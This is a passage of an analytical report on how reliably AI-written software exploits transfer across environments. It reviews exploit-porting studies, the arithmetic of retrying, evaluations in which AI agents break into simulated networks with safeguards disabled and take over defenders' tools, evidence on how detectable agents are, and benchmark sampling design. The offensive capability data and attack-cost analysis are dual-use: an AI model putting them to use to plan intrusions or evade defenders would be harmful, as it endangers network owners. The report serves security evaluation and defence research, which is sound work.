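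Maar could choose flaws that would make the exploits portable. *Aftershock* and ExploitGym assigned the flaws, so an agent given a flaw that depends on the details of one kernel couldn't swap it for a more portable one. Comparing Maar's exploits with the agents' would therefore partly measure the effect of being free to choose the flaw.

Neither Project Zero's account nor Maar's mentions AI. By 2026 an expert might well have used an agent without saying so, which makes these accounts imperfect examples of what people can do unaided. The older studies don't have this problem because they used exploits and test inputs written before agents were any good at writing them.

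### Old exploits on thousands of versions

The largest test of unchanged exploits used Java libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. In *A Large-scale Empirical Study on the Generalizability of Disclosed Java Library Vulnerability Exploits*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 259 exploits for vulnerabilities disclosed before December 2024. They ran each exploit on every version of its library, changing nothing else, and separately worked out by hand which versions were vulnerable.

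The exploits worked unchanged on 11,931 of 14,378 vulnerable versions, or 83%. The average was 81% per vulnerability and 80% per library, so libraries with many versions didn't distort the result much. An earlier study by Dai and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, found a rate of 79% across 470 versions.

Two experienced researchers then tried to adapt the exploits to the other 2,447 versions and succeeded on 1,885, which raised the total to 96%.

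| Why the exploit failed | Versions | Fixed by hand | Average time, by type of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong environment, such as the wrong Java version | 164 | 154 (94%) | 3 to 21 minutes |
| The library's code had changed | 1,611 | 1,432 (89%) | 14 to 26 minutes |
| The exploit ran but didn't demonstrate the flaw | 672 | 299 (44%) | 37 to 55 minutes |

The average fix changed only about 16 lines. In 69 of the 299 cases in the last row, the exploit still triggered the flaw, and only its check for success was out of date.

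The 83% is far above the 15% that *CrossPloit* found for Python web software. In the Java study, unchanged exploits also worked on about 90% of the vulnerable versions missing from Snyk, the most complete of the five databases that Chen and colleagues checked. So the gap probably isn't due to *CrossPloit* trying only releases that the public databases had missed.

A better explanation may be how the missed versions differed from the listed ones. *CrossPloit*'s releases were older than the ones known to be vulnerable, so more of the surrounding code had changed. Only 144 of the 1,104 missed Java versions on which the exploits worked were older than the listed range. Most of the others were missed because Snyk had overlooked a parallel branch or named the wrong library. So a transfer rate can depend heavily on which versions the researchers try, even when people wrote all the exploits.

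Neither rate is a good baseline for the browser and kernel exploits that AI agents write. Many of the Java "exploits" only demonstrate the faulty behaviour, and most don't depend on memory layout. The closest AI figure is the three of 34 Android adaptations that needed no change to the exploit's code. The software is so different that we would learn almost nothing about how human and AI authors differ by comparing that figure with the 83%.

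Automated tools also helped people port exploits before AI agents could do it. For example, Jiang and colleagues built AEM, a tool that adapts Linux kernel exploits to other kernel versions. An attacker without an AI agent might still have such a tool, so it belongs in the human baseline.

### Public exploits in other people's hands

An attacker who downloads someone else's exploit also has to work out how to use it. *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018) measured how hard this is. Five experienced analysts tried to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux software from public reports. A crash counted as success, so the study mostly tested proofs of concept rather than full exploits.

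With reports from only one website, the analysts succeeded 4.5% to 43.8% of the time, depending on the site. When they combined all the available references and filled gaps with standard settings, they reproduced 202 flaws, or 54.9%. They then spent another 2,000 hours on the 166 failures, about 12 hours each, and reproduced all but 15, bringing the total to 95.9%.

Most of the failures had little to do with brittleness. The most common problem, in 74 cases, was that the analysts' default way of running the proof of concept was wrong. In another 38, the problem was the proof of concept itself, which might contain errors or lack a file. The environment mattered in fewer cases, including 43 where the software needed particular installation options. Three flaws existed only in a modification that SUSE, a Linux supplier, had made to a set of basic tools. The report gave a vulnerable version number,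 but the same version on Ubuntu didn't have the flaws.

Configuration mattered much more in the Linux kernel. *KERNJC* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 66 kernel vulnerabilities that had public proofs of concept and had been used in other researchers' papers. On kernels built with the Linux project's default settings, 32 of the 66 (48%) could not be triggered. The US National Vulnerability Database had wrong version information for four vulnerabilities, including two of those 32. Someone who trusted the database and kept the default settings could therefore have failed on 34 of the 66 (52%).

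All 66 proofs of concept worked once the researchers had the right kernel version and settings. For two of the vulnerabilities, even the public announcement left out settings that its own proof of concept needed. Linux distributors choose their own settings and often switch on more features, so the 48% isn't the share of real machines that would be safe.

Errors in the database's lists of vulnerable versions can distort a transfer rate. Ruan and colleagues could check the version information for 1,829 kernel vulnerabilities, and for 128 of them (7%) the database wrongly listed patched versions as vulnerable. Chen and colleagues found the opposite error in Java, where the same database missed about a quarter of the vulnerable versions.

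These studies suggest that experienced people, given enough time, can usually find out what is wrong when a public exploit fails. They give no reason to think that a typical public exploit works straight away for someone who didn't write it. A novice might not be able to find the problem, so AI could provide uplift both by getting existing human-written exploits to work and by writing new ones.

### How reliable expert exploits are

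A human-written kernel exploit may work only some of the time, even on a suitable machine. In *Playing for K(H)eaps*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this with exploits for 17 real flaws in how the Linux kernel handles memory. They also interviewed 11 experts about five techniques for making exploits more reliable. The experts had written an average of 24 kernel exploits each.

The experts were often wrong. Seven of the 11 thought one common technique helped with all three kinds of flaw in the study, but it helped with only one and could make exploits for the other two less reliable.

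The researchers' best combination of techniques improved reliability by 136% on average and outperformed the experts' exploits by 68%. These are relative gains, so we can't tell from them how often the exploits worked. A single exploit whose reliability rises by 136% must have started below 43%, because it can't end above 100%. But a few very poor exploits can pull up the average, since going from 5% to 50% is a gain of 900%. The experts' exploits could clearly have been more reliable, but we can't infer that they usually failed.

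The median AI-written Android exploit worked nine times in ten, but that does not show that AI-written exploits are more reliable than human-written ones. The two groups of exploits targeted different flaws, and the median leaves out the 21 vulnerabilities that the agent failed to exploit.

There is some evidence that the agent can use methods many experts didn't know. One of the five techniques was unfamiliar to eight of the 11 experts in 2022, and the agent used it or something very similar in 16 of its 17 exploits. Shehada and Qian found that the agent mostly drew on established methods, so anyone who can pay for the model may now have access to expertise that only some experts used to have.

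### Seven out of ten

Shehada and Qian also looked for published exploits for the 38 vulnerabilities their agent had triggered, and found them for ten. The agent wrote verified exploits for seven of the ten and ran out of budget on the other three.

The agent came close all three times. One attempt was the exploit that stopped working once the agent packaged it as an app. Another worked only with a debugging tool that held a race condition open. The third gained full control but damaged the kernel, which stalled before the exploit could read the secret.

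The agent succeeded on ten of the 28 vulnerabilities without a published exploit, or 36%, compared with 70% of those with one. It may do better on flaws that people have already exploited, perhaps because those flaws are easier. But with samples this small, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

The seven-out-of-ten result measures which vulnerabilities each side could exploit at all, not whose exploits are more robust. A person and an agent might exploit the same flaw, with one exploit working on every affected phone and the other only on the phone where its author tested it. Shehada and Qian report no runs of the published exploits, so the agent's result can't be compared with a human one.

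Even as a measure of coverage, the result is skewed, because people score ten out of ten on vulnerabilities that were picked for having published exploits. Perhaps nobody tried to exploit the other 28, or someone succeeded and didn't publish, so the lack of a published exploit doesn't show that people tried and failed. Nine of the ten vulnerabilities also have identifiers from 2026, so AI may have helped to write some of the "human" exploits.

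### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests human-written and AI-written exploits for the same flaws in the same set of environments. The closest result is for the single V8 flaw where Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time and the public exploits worked only sometimes. That comparison is about how reliable the exploits were, not whether they worked in other environments.

The Android vulnerabilities would be a good place to start. The agent's least reliable exploit, which worked once in ten runs, targeted a flaw that someone else had publicly exploited on a Pixel 10 Pro. Researchers could adapt the agent's exploit to that phone and run each exploit there 50 times. If both rarely worked, the flaw would probably be hard to exploit reliably, but if only the agent's rarely worked, the agent would be the more likely cause.

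A full comparison would need many pairs of exploits, each with one written by a person and one by an AI agent. The person and the agent should start with the same machine and the same instructions about how widely the exploit has to work. The researchers would have to record any AI the person used. They should then run both finished exploits repeatedly, without changing them, on the original machine and on the same set of other vulnerable machines.

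The seven Android vulnerabilities with both human-written and AI-written exploits wouldn't be enough to show which kind travels better. If both kinds travel equally well, so that either is equally likely to do better on a given vulnerability, a split of six to one or wider would still happen by chance 12.5% of the time. With 20 vulnerabilities, a split of 15 to five or wider would happen only about 4% of the time. Testing the same seven on more machines would help less than adding vulnerabilities, because an exploit tends to get similar results on similar machines.

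The researchers could then test adaptation by giving every exploit, whoever wrote it, to both a person and an agent. Otherwise, an exploit might seem portable only because its author was good at repairing it. If people adapted both kinds of exploit with less effort than the agent did, their advantage would come from porting exploits rather than from how they write them. The experiment would also test Forescout's suspicion that its researcher might have ported the controller exploit faster without the agent.

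## What a failed attempt costs an attacker

A failure matters less if the attacker can try again, whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit. People who think brittleness limits uplift tend to assume that most failures end the attack, while those who think it only forces attackers to retry assume that hardly any do.

### The arithmetic of retrying

If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

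1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. Some benchmarks allow retries without lowering the score. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted a challenge as solved if an agent succeeded in any of five attempts, so an agent with a 20% chance per attempt should score about 67%. That is a fair estimate for an attacker who can try five times, but it is more than three times too high for one who can try only once.

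The earlier formula, P = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q), allows for a chance q that a failure ends the attack. It is the sum of the probabilities of getting in on each attempt. The attacker gets in on the first attempt with probability p. Getting in on the second requires a failure that doesn't end the attack, then a success, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q)p. Each further attempt multiplies this by another (1 − p)(1 − q).

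| Chance that each attempt works (p) | No failure ends the attack (q = 0) | q = 10% | q = 50% | Every failure ends it (q = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The two views differ most for unreliable exploits. Whether a failure ends the attack matters little when an exploit works 90% of the time, but when it works 5% of the time, even a 10% chance of being shut out after each failure cuts the chance of success from 100% to about a third. The 100% figures assume the attacker can keep trying indefinitely. To have a 95% chance of getting in, an attacker would need nine attempts with the 30% exploit and 59 with the 5% one.

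All of this assumes a single target. Suppose instead that 100 servers run the same vulnerable software, the attacker would accept any of them, and p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 30%. If a failure ends the attack on that server, the attacker makes 100 attempts and gets into about 30 servers. If the attacker can keep retrying, getting into all 100 takes about 333 attempts. Both cases take about 3.3 attempts per success, but in the first, the attacker loses about 70 targets. Brittleness is therefore a bigger problem for an attacker who wants to get into one particular company than for one who would accept any company.

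An attacker loses more from a failed attempt on one server if it warns the owners of others. If the flaw was previously unknown, the attempt might even lead the developers to find and fix it. An attacker using a known vulnerability has less to lose, because the fix is already public.

### When retrying doesn't help

The formulas assume independent attempts, but an exploit written for the wrong version will keep failing. Suppose an exploit can work on only a share v of targets, and that on those targets each attempt succeeds with probability r. If failures never end the attack, the chance of getting into a randomly chosen target within n attempts is

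v(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ).

Three quite different exploits can then have the same success rate on the first try.

| Exploit | Success on first attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Works 30% of the time on every target | 30% | 97% |
| Works half the time on 60% of targets | 30% | 60% |
| Always works on 30% of targets | 30% | 30% |

A tester who runs each exploit once per machine can't tell these apart. For the exploit in the last row, only adaptation helps.

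In the middle case, each failure makes it less likely that the exploit can work on the target. After three failures, that chance has fallen from 60% to 16%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen from 30% to 8%. If each attempt also risks alerting someone, an attacker who keeps going takes the same risk for a much smaller chance of success.

There is good evidence that whole attacks by AI agents fail in this correlated way. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 attacks on two simulated networks. The attacking agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, played the roles of five well-known state hacking groups, and faced an AI defender working at the same time. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on the military network failed. Changing the group or the defender's model didn't change which side won.

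Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but all ten attempts on the military network failed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 99.9%. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 20 runs, the chance of all ten being on the same network would have been about one in 92,000.

The reason the military network held out is less clear. Each session lasted about six hours, including a half-hour head start for the defender. In the team's earlier tests, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military network completely, compared with four for a company network. If these were the same networks, as seems likely, six hours may have been too short even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues think longer sessions would have made no difference, because the attackers had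 stopped trying anything new and kept scanning the same machines. That is a reason to doubt that more time would have helped the same agent, but a better model might not have got stuck.

An older result shows both independent and correlated failures. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine simulated networks. On a copy of the network from the Equifax data breach, the model stole all the personal data in two of five trials. If each trial had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time, so retrying was worthwhile there. On five of the other networks, the model made progress only when it had a special set of hacking tools, so more trials without them would probably have failed too.

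In a UK AI Security Institute test published in December 2026, changing the model had a similar effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on a simulated company network that two newer OpenAI models broke into every time. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Still, these results suggest that a second attempt is most useful when it differs from the first. The first two views are both consistent with this. Even when a failure alerts no one, it is much less of an obstacle if the agent can learn from it than if the agent will repeat it.

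### Failures that only cost money

Many of an attacker's failures happen while developing the exploit, on machines the attacker owns, so they cost money but can't end the attack. Shehada and Qian's Android study has the best accounts of these costs. The median successful exploit cost $321, but the whole project cost $28,770, or $1,692 for each of the 17 verified exploits.

Failed runs account for most of the $1,692 spent per exploit. Runs on the 21 vulnerabilities that the agent triggered but couldn't exploit cost $20,692, or 72% of the total. Screening candidates and trying to trigger the ones that turned out to be unreachable cost only about $1,590. Per exploit, that works out to roughly $1,220 for failed runs, $380 for the successful run, and $90 for screening and unreachable candidates.

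A failed run cost $985 on average, more than two and a half times as much as a successful one. In 16 of the 21 failures, the agent ran out of money. In the other five, it concluded that the flaw couldn't be turned into an exploit and stopped. If the 16 each used about the full $1,250, the other five cost about $140 each. An agent that could recognise every hopeless case that quickly would have brought the cost per exploit down to about $650. That estimate is optimistic, because some of the 16 might not have been hopeless. In two of them, the agent had already produced a working exploit and ran out of money while trying to get it through the independent check.

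For an attacker deciding whether to start, $1,692 is a better estimate of the cost than $321, because nobody knows in advance which runs will succeed. That is still a small amount for a working Android exploit, and the attacker pays it only once. Spread over 1,000 phones, it comes to $1.69 each, plus the cost of adapting the exploit and delivering it. In this part of an attack, the people who see brittleness as an added expense seem to be right.

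On the victim's phone, how much a failure hurts the attacker depends partly on the exploit. Some of Shehada and Qian's most reliable exploits could safely retry after a miss, so one run could include several attempts, and only the last one mattered. If a miss crashes the phone, the user may notice, though Shehada and Qian didn't test how users would react.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

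Breaking into a company's network usually involves failed attempts on the company's own machines. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the strongest published result of this kind. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short.

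Successful runs were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the model's success rate on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, since the attackers in Balassone and colleagues' study also succeeded every time on one network and never on another.

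More importantly, the runs don't show what consequences an attacker would have faced for failing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits that the institute acknowledges. The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch for attacks and respond, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. Because of a setup mistake, the models began with more access to internal systems than the institute intended, much like an attacker who already had a foothold. They may therefore have skipped some of the early failures that a real intruder would have had to survive.

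As a rough estimate, if defenders have a fixed 1% chance of shutting the attacker out in each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours has an 86% chance of finishing. That falls to 45% if the hourly chance is 5%, and to 20% if it is 10%. The real chance would vary with what the agent was doing, and nobody has measured it for Zero Energy, but the same 12 perfect runs are consistent with an attacker who would usually succeed or usually fail against active defenders.

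By the same calculation, a faster attack is more likely to finish. At 5% an hour, an attack that takes GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours would finish 11% of the time, compared with 45% for one that takes GPT-6.2 Astra's median time. A newer model can therefore be more dangerous on a watched network even if it is no better at hiding, provided that working faster doesn't attract more attention each hour.

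### How noisy the agents are

The chance that a failure ends an attack depends on whether defenders notice it and then manage to stop the attack. Some evidence suggests that AI agents are easy to notice. The *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), from the software-security non-profit OWASP, reports that agents working alone often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while attacks in which a person guided the AI could be quieter. Both approaches reduced, but did not eliminate, the need for expertise.

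If this holds generally, noise reduces uplift most for people who can't supervise an agent themselves. An expert may be able to stop an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, much as Forescout's researcher had to steer its agent away from wrong explanations. A novice who leaves the agent to work alone won't catch these failures.

Failed attempts expose an attacker only if the victim detects them. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes setting several models to work on a test version of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event, but a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. The value of q therefore depends on the victim as well as the agent.

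One of the models in that exercise found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and looked for mistakes in the platform's setup rather than trying brittle memory exploits. The exercise did not show whether the alerts would have stopped a real attacker.

Agents may also be getting better at breaking in faster than they are getting better at avoiding notice. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion tasks it was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. The suite has only 22 challenges, so small differences are weak evidence. If the gap is real, though, it would make tests without defenders increasingly misleading, because they measure the skills that are improving and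 leave out evasion.

### Networks with a live defender

Few tests include an active defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested the same kind of attacking agent on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and, on two of the networks, had an hour to collect secrets from the machines. The defended runs had a defender on one machine, a separate defender on every machine, or one central defender managing all the machines.

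| Defence | Secrets captured, small network | Secrets captured, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender for all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The central defender cost less than $7 in every run. The paper's headline result, that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, excludes the runs with only one defended machine, where the attacker still got 60% or more of the secrets. On the larger network, defending one machine made almost no difference because the attacker could use others with the same flaw.

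The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear that failures end attacks, because most of the effect seems to have come earlier, when the defenders closed off the machines. The defenders knew the network, had administrator access, and began doing this within minutes. On the larger network, they blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company can't do that, since its staff and customers need the servers. In one of the runs with a single defended machine, the defender locked itself out.

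Blocking an attacker from the start lowers p, the chance that an attempt works, while noticing and responding to a failed attempt raises q. These experiments combined the two effects, so we can't use them to estimate q. To separate the effects, researchers could let a defender respond to attacks but not change anything beforehand.

The same team also tested defenders on two more realistic networks, giving the defenders half an hour to prepare. On a military network, the attacker went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. On a company network, the attacker still got in, but it progressed about a third as fast and took over 45% fewer machines. The military result was partly due to security measures that were already in place. A smaller defending model did just as well there as Opus 4.6, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its success to those measures.

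On the company network, the smaller model noticed the attacker in a tenth of the time Opus 4.6 took. But it still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because it locked itself out and didn't change the passwords and other credentials the attacker could use. This is the clearest published evidence that detection alone doesn't make a failed attempt set the attacker back. If defenders notice an attacker but can't stop it, q is close to zero.

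In Balassone and colleagues' ten successful attacks, the defenders had monitoring tools and a head start, and were watching throughout. In eight of them, the attackers took over the defenders' management software and used it to control machines. Adding a defender can therefore give attackers another target.

All these defenders were AI agents, and the attackers ran on a model from early 2026. Human security teams may be slower to respond but better at judging what matters, and newer attackers are much stronger. In these tests, a prepared defender sometimes stopped an agent completely and sometimes only slowed it down. The tests didn't measure how often a single failed exploit would end an attack on a typical company.

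### Rehearsal and the live attempt

An attacker who can buy the target phone or download the server software can make most of the mistakes in private. This lets the attacker raise p before the first live attempt, but it doesn't lower q, because a failure on the victim's machine still has the same consequences.

Suppose an exploit for Larch, the imaginary file server, has a 30% chance of working on a live server, and half of all failures there end the attack. The attacker then has a 46% chance of eventually getting in. If the attacker first adapts the exploit on a private copy until it works 90% of the time, and the live server matches the copy, that chance rises to 95%, even though half of live failures still end the attack.

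If the copy is a poor match, rehearsal helps less. Say that only 60% of live servers are close enough to the copy for the exploit to work, and that it never works on the rest. Combining the two formulas, the chance of getting into a random server is

v × r ÷ (r + (1 − r)q),

or 57% when v is 60%, r is 90% and q is 50%. Further practice on the same copy could raise this to 60% at most, even if the exploit became perfectly reliable. To do better, the attacker would need to know more about the servers that differ, or be able to adapt the exploit during the attack itself.

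A failed attempt can also end an attack by breaking the target, even if no defender intervenes, as when Forescout's agent broke the controller it was attacking. Breaking a live target may cause damage without giving the attacker access, which would be a failure for a spy but possibly a success for a saboteur.

Assuming that an attacker can retry without penalty is realistic in some tests and generous in others. Android exploits are developed in private, so an attacker with similar equipment could expect to pay about what Shehada and Qian did, $1,692. In Zero Energy, the simulated network represents the victim's own machines, so in a real attack a security team could have seen almost everything the agent tried during those 15 hours. The median cost of $168 is for an attack that nobody responds to. On a well-defended network, the attacker might have to pay that several times or might get only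 one attempt.

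## How tests should choose their environments

A test like Zero Energy supports conclusions about other targets only if its designers choose environments that resemble those targets. Pollsters face the same problem when they survey a thousand people to learn about a country, and many of their methods apply here too.

### Which targets the result is about

Before choosing any machines, test designers need to decide which population they want to learn about. For the imaginary file server Larch, that might be every machine running it, or only those reachable from the internet. An exploit's success rate could be several times higher in one population than in the other.

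Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) were unusually clear about how they chose the flaws in *CVE-Bench*. They started with every flaw that the US National Vulnerability Database published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. They kept critical flaws in free, open-source web applications, and dropped any that affected only one platform or that they couldn't reproduce, which left 40. Given a short description of each flaw, the best agents exploited up to 13% in five attempts.

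The 13% therefore applies to critical flaws in open-source web applications that a research team can rebuild, not to commercial software or to flaws found only on Windows. Dropping flaws that nobody could reproduce is hard to avoid, but it probably removed a lot of software that is awkward to set up.

The choice of vulnerabilities can greatly change the result. Earlier test sets suggested that agents could exploit about 60% of real vulnerabilities. Kang (2025), in the talk *CVE-Bench*, called those sets unrepresentative and put the figure at 10–15% for vulnerabilities from the national database.

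Both figures are now badly out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% on CVE-Bench for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when the model was given neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks, but the score would still have been about 77% if the model had failed the other six. The flaws became public in mid-2024, so the model may have learned about them in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

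CVE-Bench tests each flaw in only one build and one configuration, so even a perfect sample of flaws couldn't show how often an exploit fails when the same application runs in a different environment.

### What to vary

To learn how brittle an exploit is, testers have to vary the software version, the configuration, the mitigations, the surrounding services and the defenders. They can change one of these at a time or sample whole machines as people run them.

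*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, March 2026) is the cleanest example of a test that changes only one thing. It used six versions of a simulated company network that differed only in the machines' network addresses. An attacker had to find a particular server and steal its data. The researchers trained several agents on five versions, then tested them on the sixth.

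One trained agent won every game on the first five versions of the network but none on the sixth, where an agent choosing moves at random won 6%. The trained agent had treated familiar situations as new when the addresses changed. An agent that identified machines by their role instead of their address won 66%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model, won 250 of 263 games (95%) without any training on the network.

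This is good evidence that a seemingly irrelevant change can defeat an agent that has memorised its environment, and that language models are much less sensitive to this change. It is weak evidence about exploits, because attacks in the simulator are moves in a game, not working programs. The test also held out only one version. The 263 games give a precise win rate for that version's addresses, but the language model's win rate had varied substantially across the other five versions.

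*PACEbench*, by Liu and colleagues, instead makes the surroundings progressively more realistic. It has 17 challenges with a single vulnerable machine, seven with several machines, and five where the attacker must break into one machine to reach the next. In another three, a firewall that filters web traffic protects the vulnerable application. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, scored 41% on the challenges with a single machine, 26% on those with several, 27% on those that required moving between machines, and zero on those with a firewall. Several models could exploit one flaw when the vulnerable machine was alone, but none could when other machines were present.

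There were only three defended targets, each with a different firewall. All seven models scored zero on them, and Liu and colleagues concluded that then-current models could not get past such defences. With up to five attempts per model on each target, there were as many as 105 failures, which is strong evidence about those models and those three firewalls. But for any one model, failing on all three targets is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 70% on similar targets. The models tested were also much weaker than today's.

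Changing one setting at a time shows what caused a failure but can miss the effects of combinations. Five dimensions with three settings each make 243 combinations, many of which may be rare in practice. An owner who never installs updates has probably neglected other security settings too, so old versions and weak settings tend to occur together. A tester who mixes settings at random will create too many machines with old software but strong settings. Sampling real deployments avoids this, although it makes the cause of each failure harder to find.

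Holding part of a test fixed can also inflate scores on benchmarks that don't involve attacks. KernelBench, which tests whether AI can write correct code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not how they were arranged in memory. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

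Uncontrolled changes in a test's environment can distort its scores. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in one section and lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 points. Zhu, Jin and colleagues therefore advise freezing the environment when a benchmark is released, much as ExploitBench pins its builds. But a frozen sample becomes outdated as the machines people use change. Designers can freeze each edition of a test and draw a new sample for the next one.

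### Four ways to choose environments

| Method | How testers choose | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | They use whatever is easy to set up | Can the agent succeed anywhere? |
| Random | Every deployment has the same chance of selection | How often would it succeed on a typical deployment? |
| Stratified | They divide deployments into groups, sample each group, and weight the results by group size | How often would it succeed overall, and in each group? |
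| Worst-case | They look for the conditions that most favour the attacker | How bad could it get? |

Most published exploit tests use convenience samples. These can show that an agent can write a certain kind of exploit, since one real success is enough, but they can't give a success rate for environments outside the test, however many tasks they include.

Suppose testers sort Larch servers into three groups and measure an agent's success rate in each.

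| Environment | Share of deployments | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent build, all defences on | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Recent build, some defences off | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Old build, few defences | 10% | 80% | 8 points |
| All deployments | 100% | | 26% |

The unweighted average of the three rates is 43%, which would be right only if the groups were equally common. A tester who used only the old build, perhaps because it was easiest to set up, would report 80%.

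The weights can also be wrong. If the old build made up 20% of deployments and the best-protected group 50%, the average would be 33%. Testers should publish the rate for each group so that anyone with better data on what people run can recalculate the average. PACEbench's overall score is also a weighted average, with its four categories weighted at 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Its designers chose those weights, which don't represent how common each kind of target is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score of 24% is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate the share of real targets the model could get into.

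A large random sample would give about the right average for Larch without any weights, but a small one may miss the rare group. If testers pick 20 servers at random, there is a 12% chance that none of them has the old build, which accounts for almost a third of the successful attacks. Stratified sampling guarantees that the test includes every group, but it requires knowing the size of each group, and people outside the supplier may not know this for many kinds of software.

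The 26% average, even if correct, applies to an attacker who picks targets without regard to how well protected they are. An attacker who can recognise old builds from outside will attack those and succeed 80% of the time.

### Why ten times ten is less than a hundred

Suppose testers have one exploit for each of ten bugs and try each exploit in ten environments. The 100 results are not independent, because a robust exploit will tend to work in most of the environments and a fragile one will tend to fail in most of them.

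Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of environments per bug and ρ measures how alike the results for the same bug are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than results for different bugs. If ρ is 1, all ten environments give the same result, so nine of them add nothing. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 100 results carry about as much information as 100 ÷ 5.5, or 18, independent ones.

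If half of the 100 attempts succeed, treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60% for the success rate. An effective sample size of 18 widens it to about 27% to 73%.

For a fixed number of results, more bugs help much more than more environments per bug. With ρ still at 0.5:

| Bugs | Environments per bug | Total results | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
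| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 10 |

With ten bugs and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample can't exceed 20, however many environments are used. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but testers can estimate ρ from their own results if they try each bug in several environments. If they use the same ten machines for every bug, results from the same machine may also be correlated, which the formula doesn't account for.

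Tasks can also be related even when each one uses a different flaw. At least three of CVE-Bench's 40 flaws were in the same version of one application. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe changing those tasks so that an agent could not solve them all at the same time.

Repeating a test on the same target has a similar limit. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how national AI safety institutes and related government bodies tested two unnamed open models on two sets of security puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). Each model tried every task ten times. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. We should expect this, because repeats average out the luck in each task but don't add new tasks.

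Repeating the tasks was still useful. On Intercode, one model had mixed results across attempts on 39 of the 79 tasks and the other on 45, so a single attempt would often have been misleading about whether a model could solve a task.

The choice of benchmark mattered more than anything else the institutes varied. The stronger model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode but only about 10% on Cybench. Rewording the instructions changed each model's Intercode score by less than six points. These were fairly weak models and both benchmarks consist of puzzles, so the comparison may not hold for stronger agents on real software. But it suggests that testers should spend more effort choosing targets than polishing prompts.

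### Replaying an exploit and running the agent again

In a new environment, testers can replay the exploit unchanged to measure how well it transfers. Or they can run the agent again, as in ExploitGym's repeat runs, to see whether it can adapt the exploit or write a new one.

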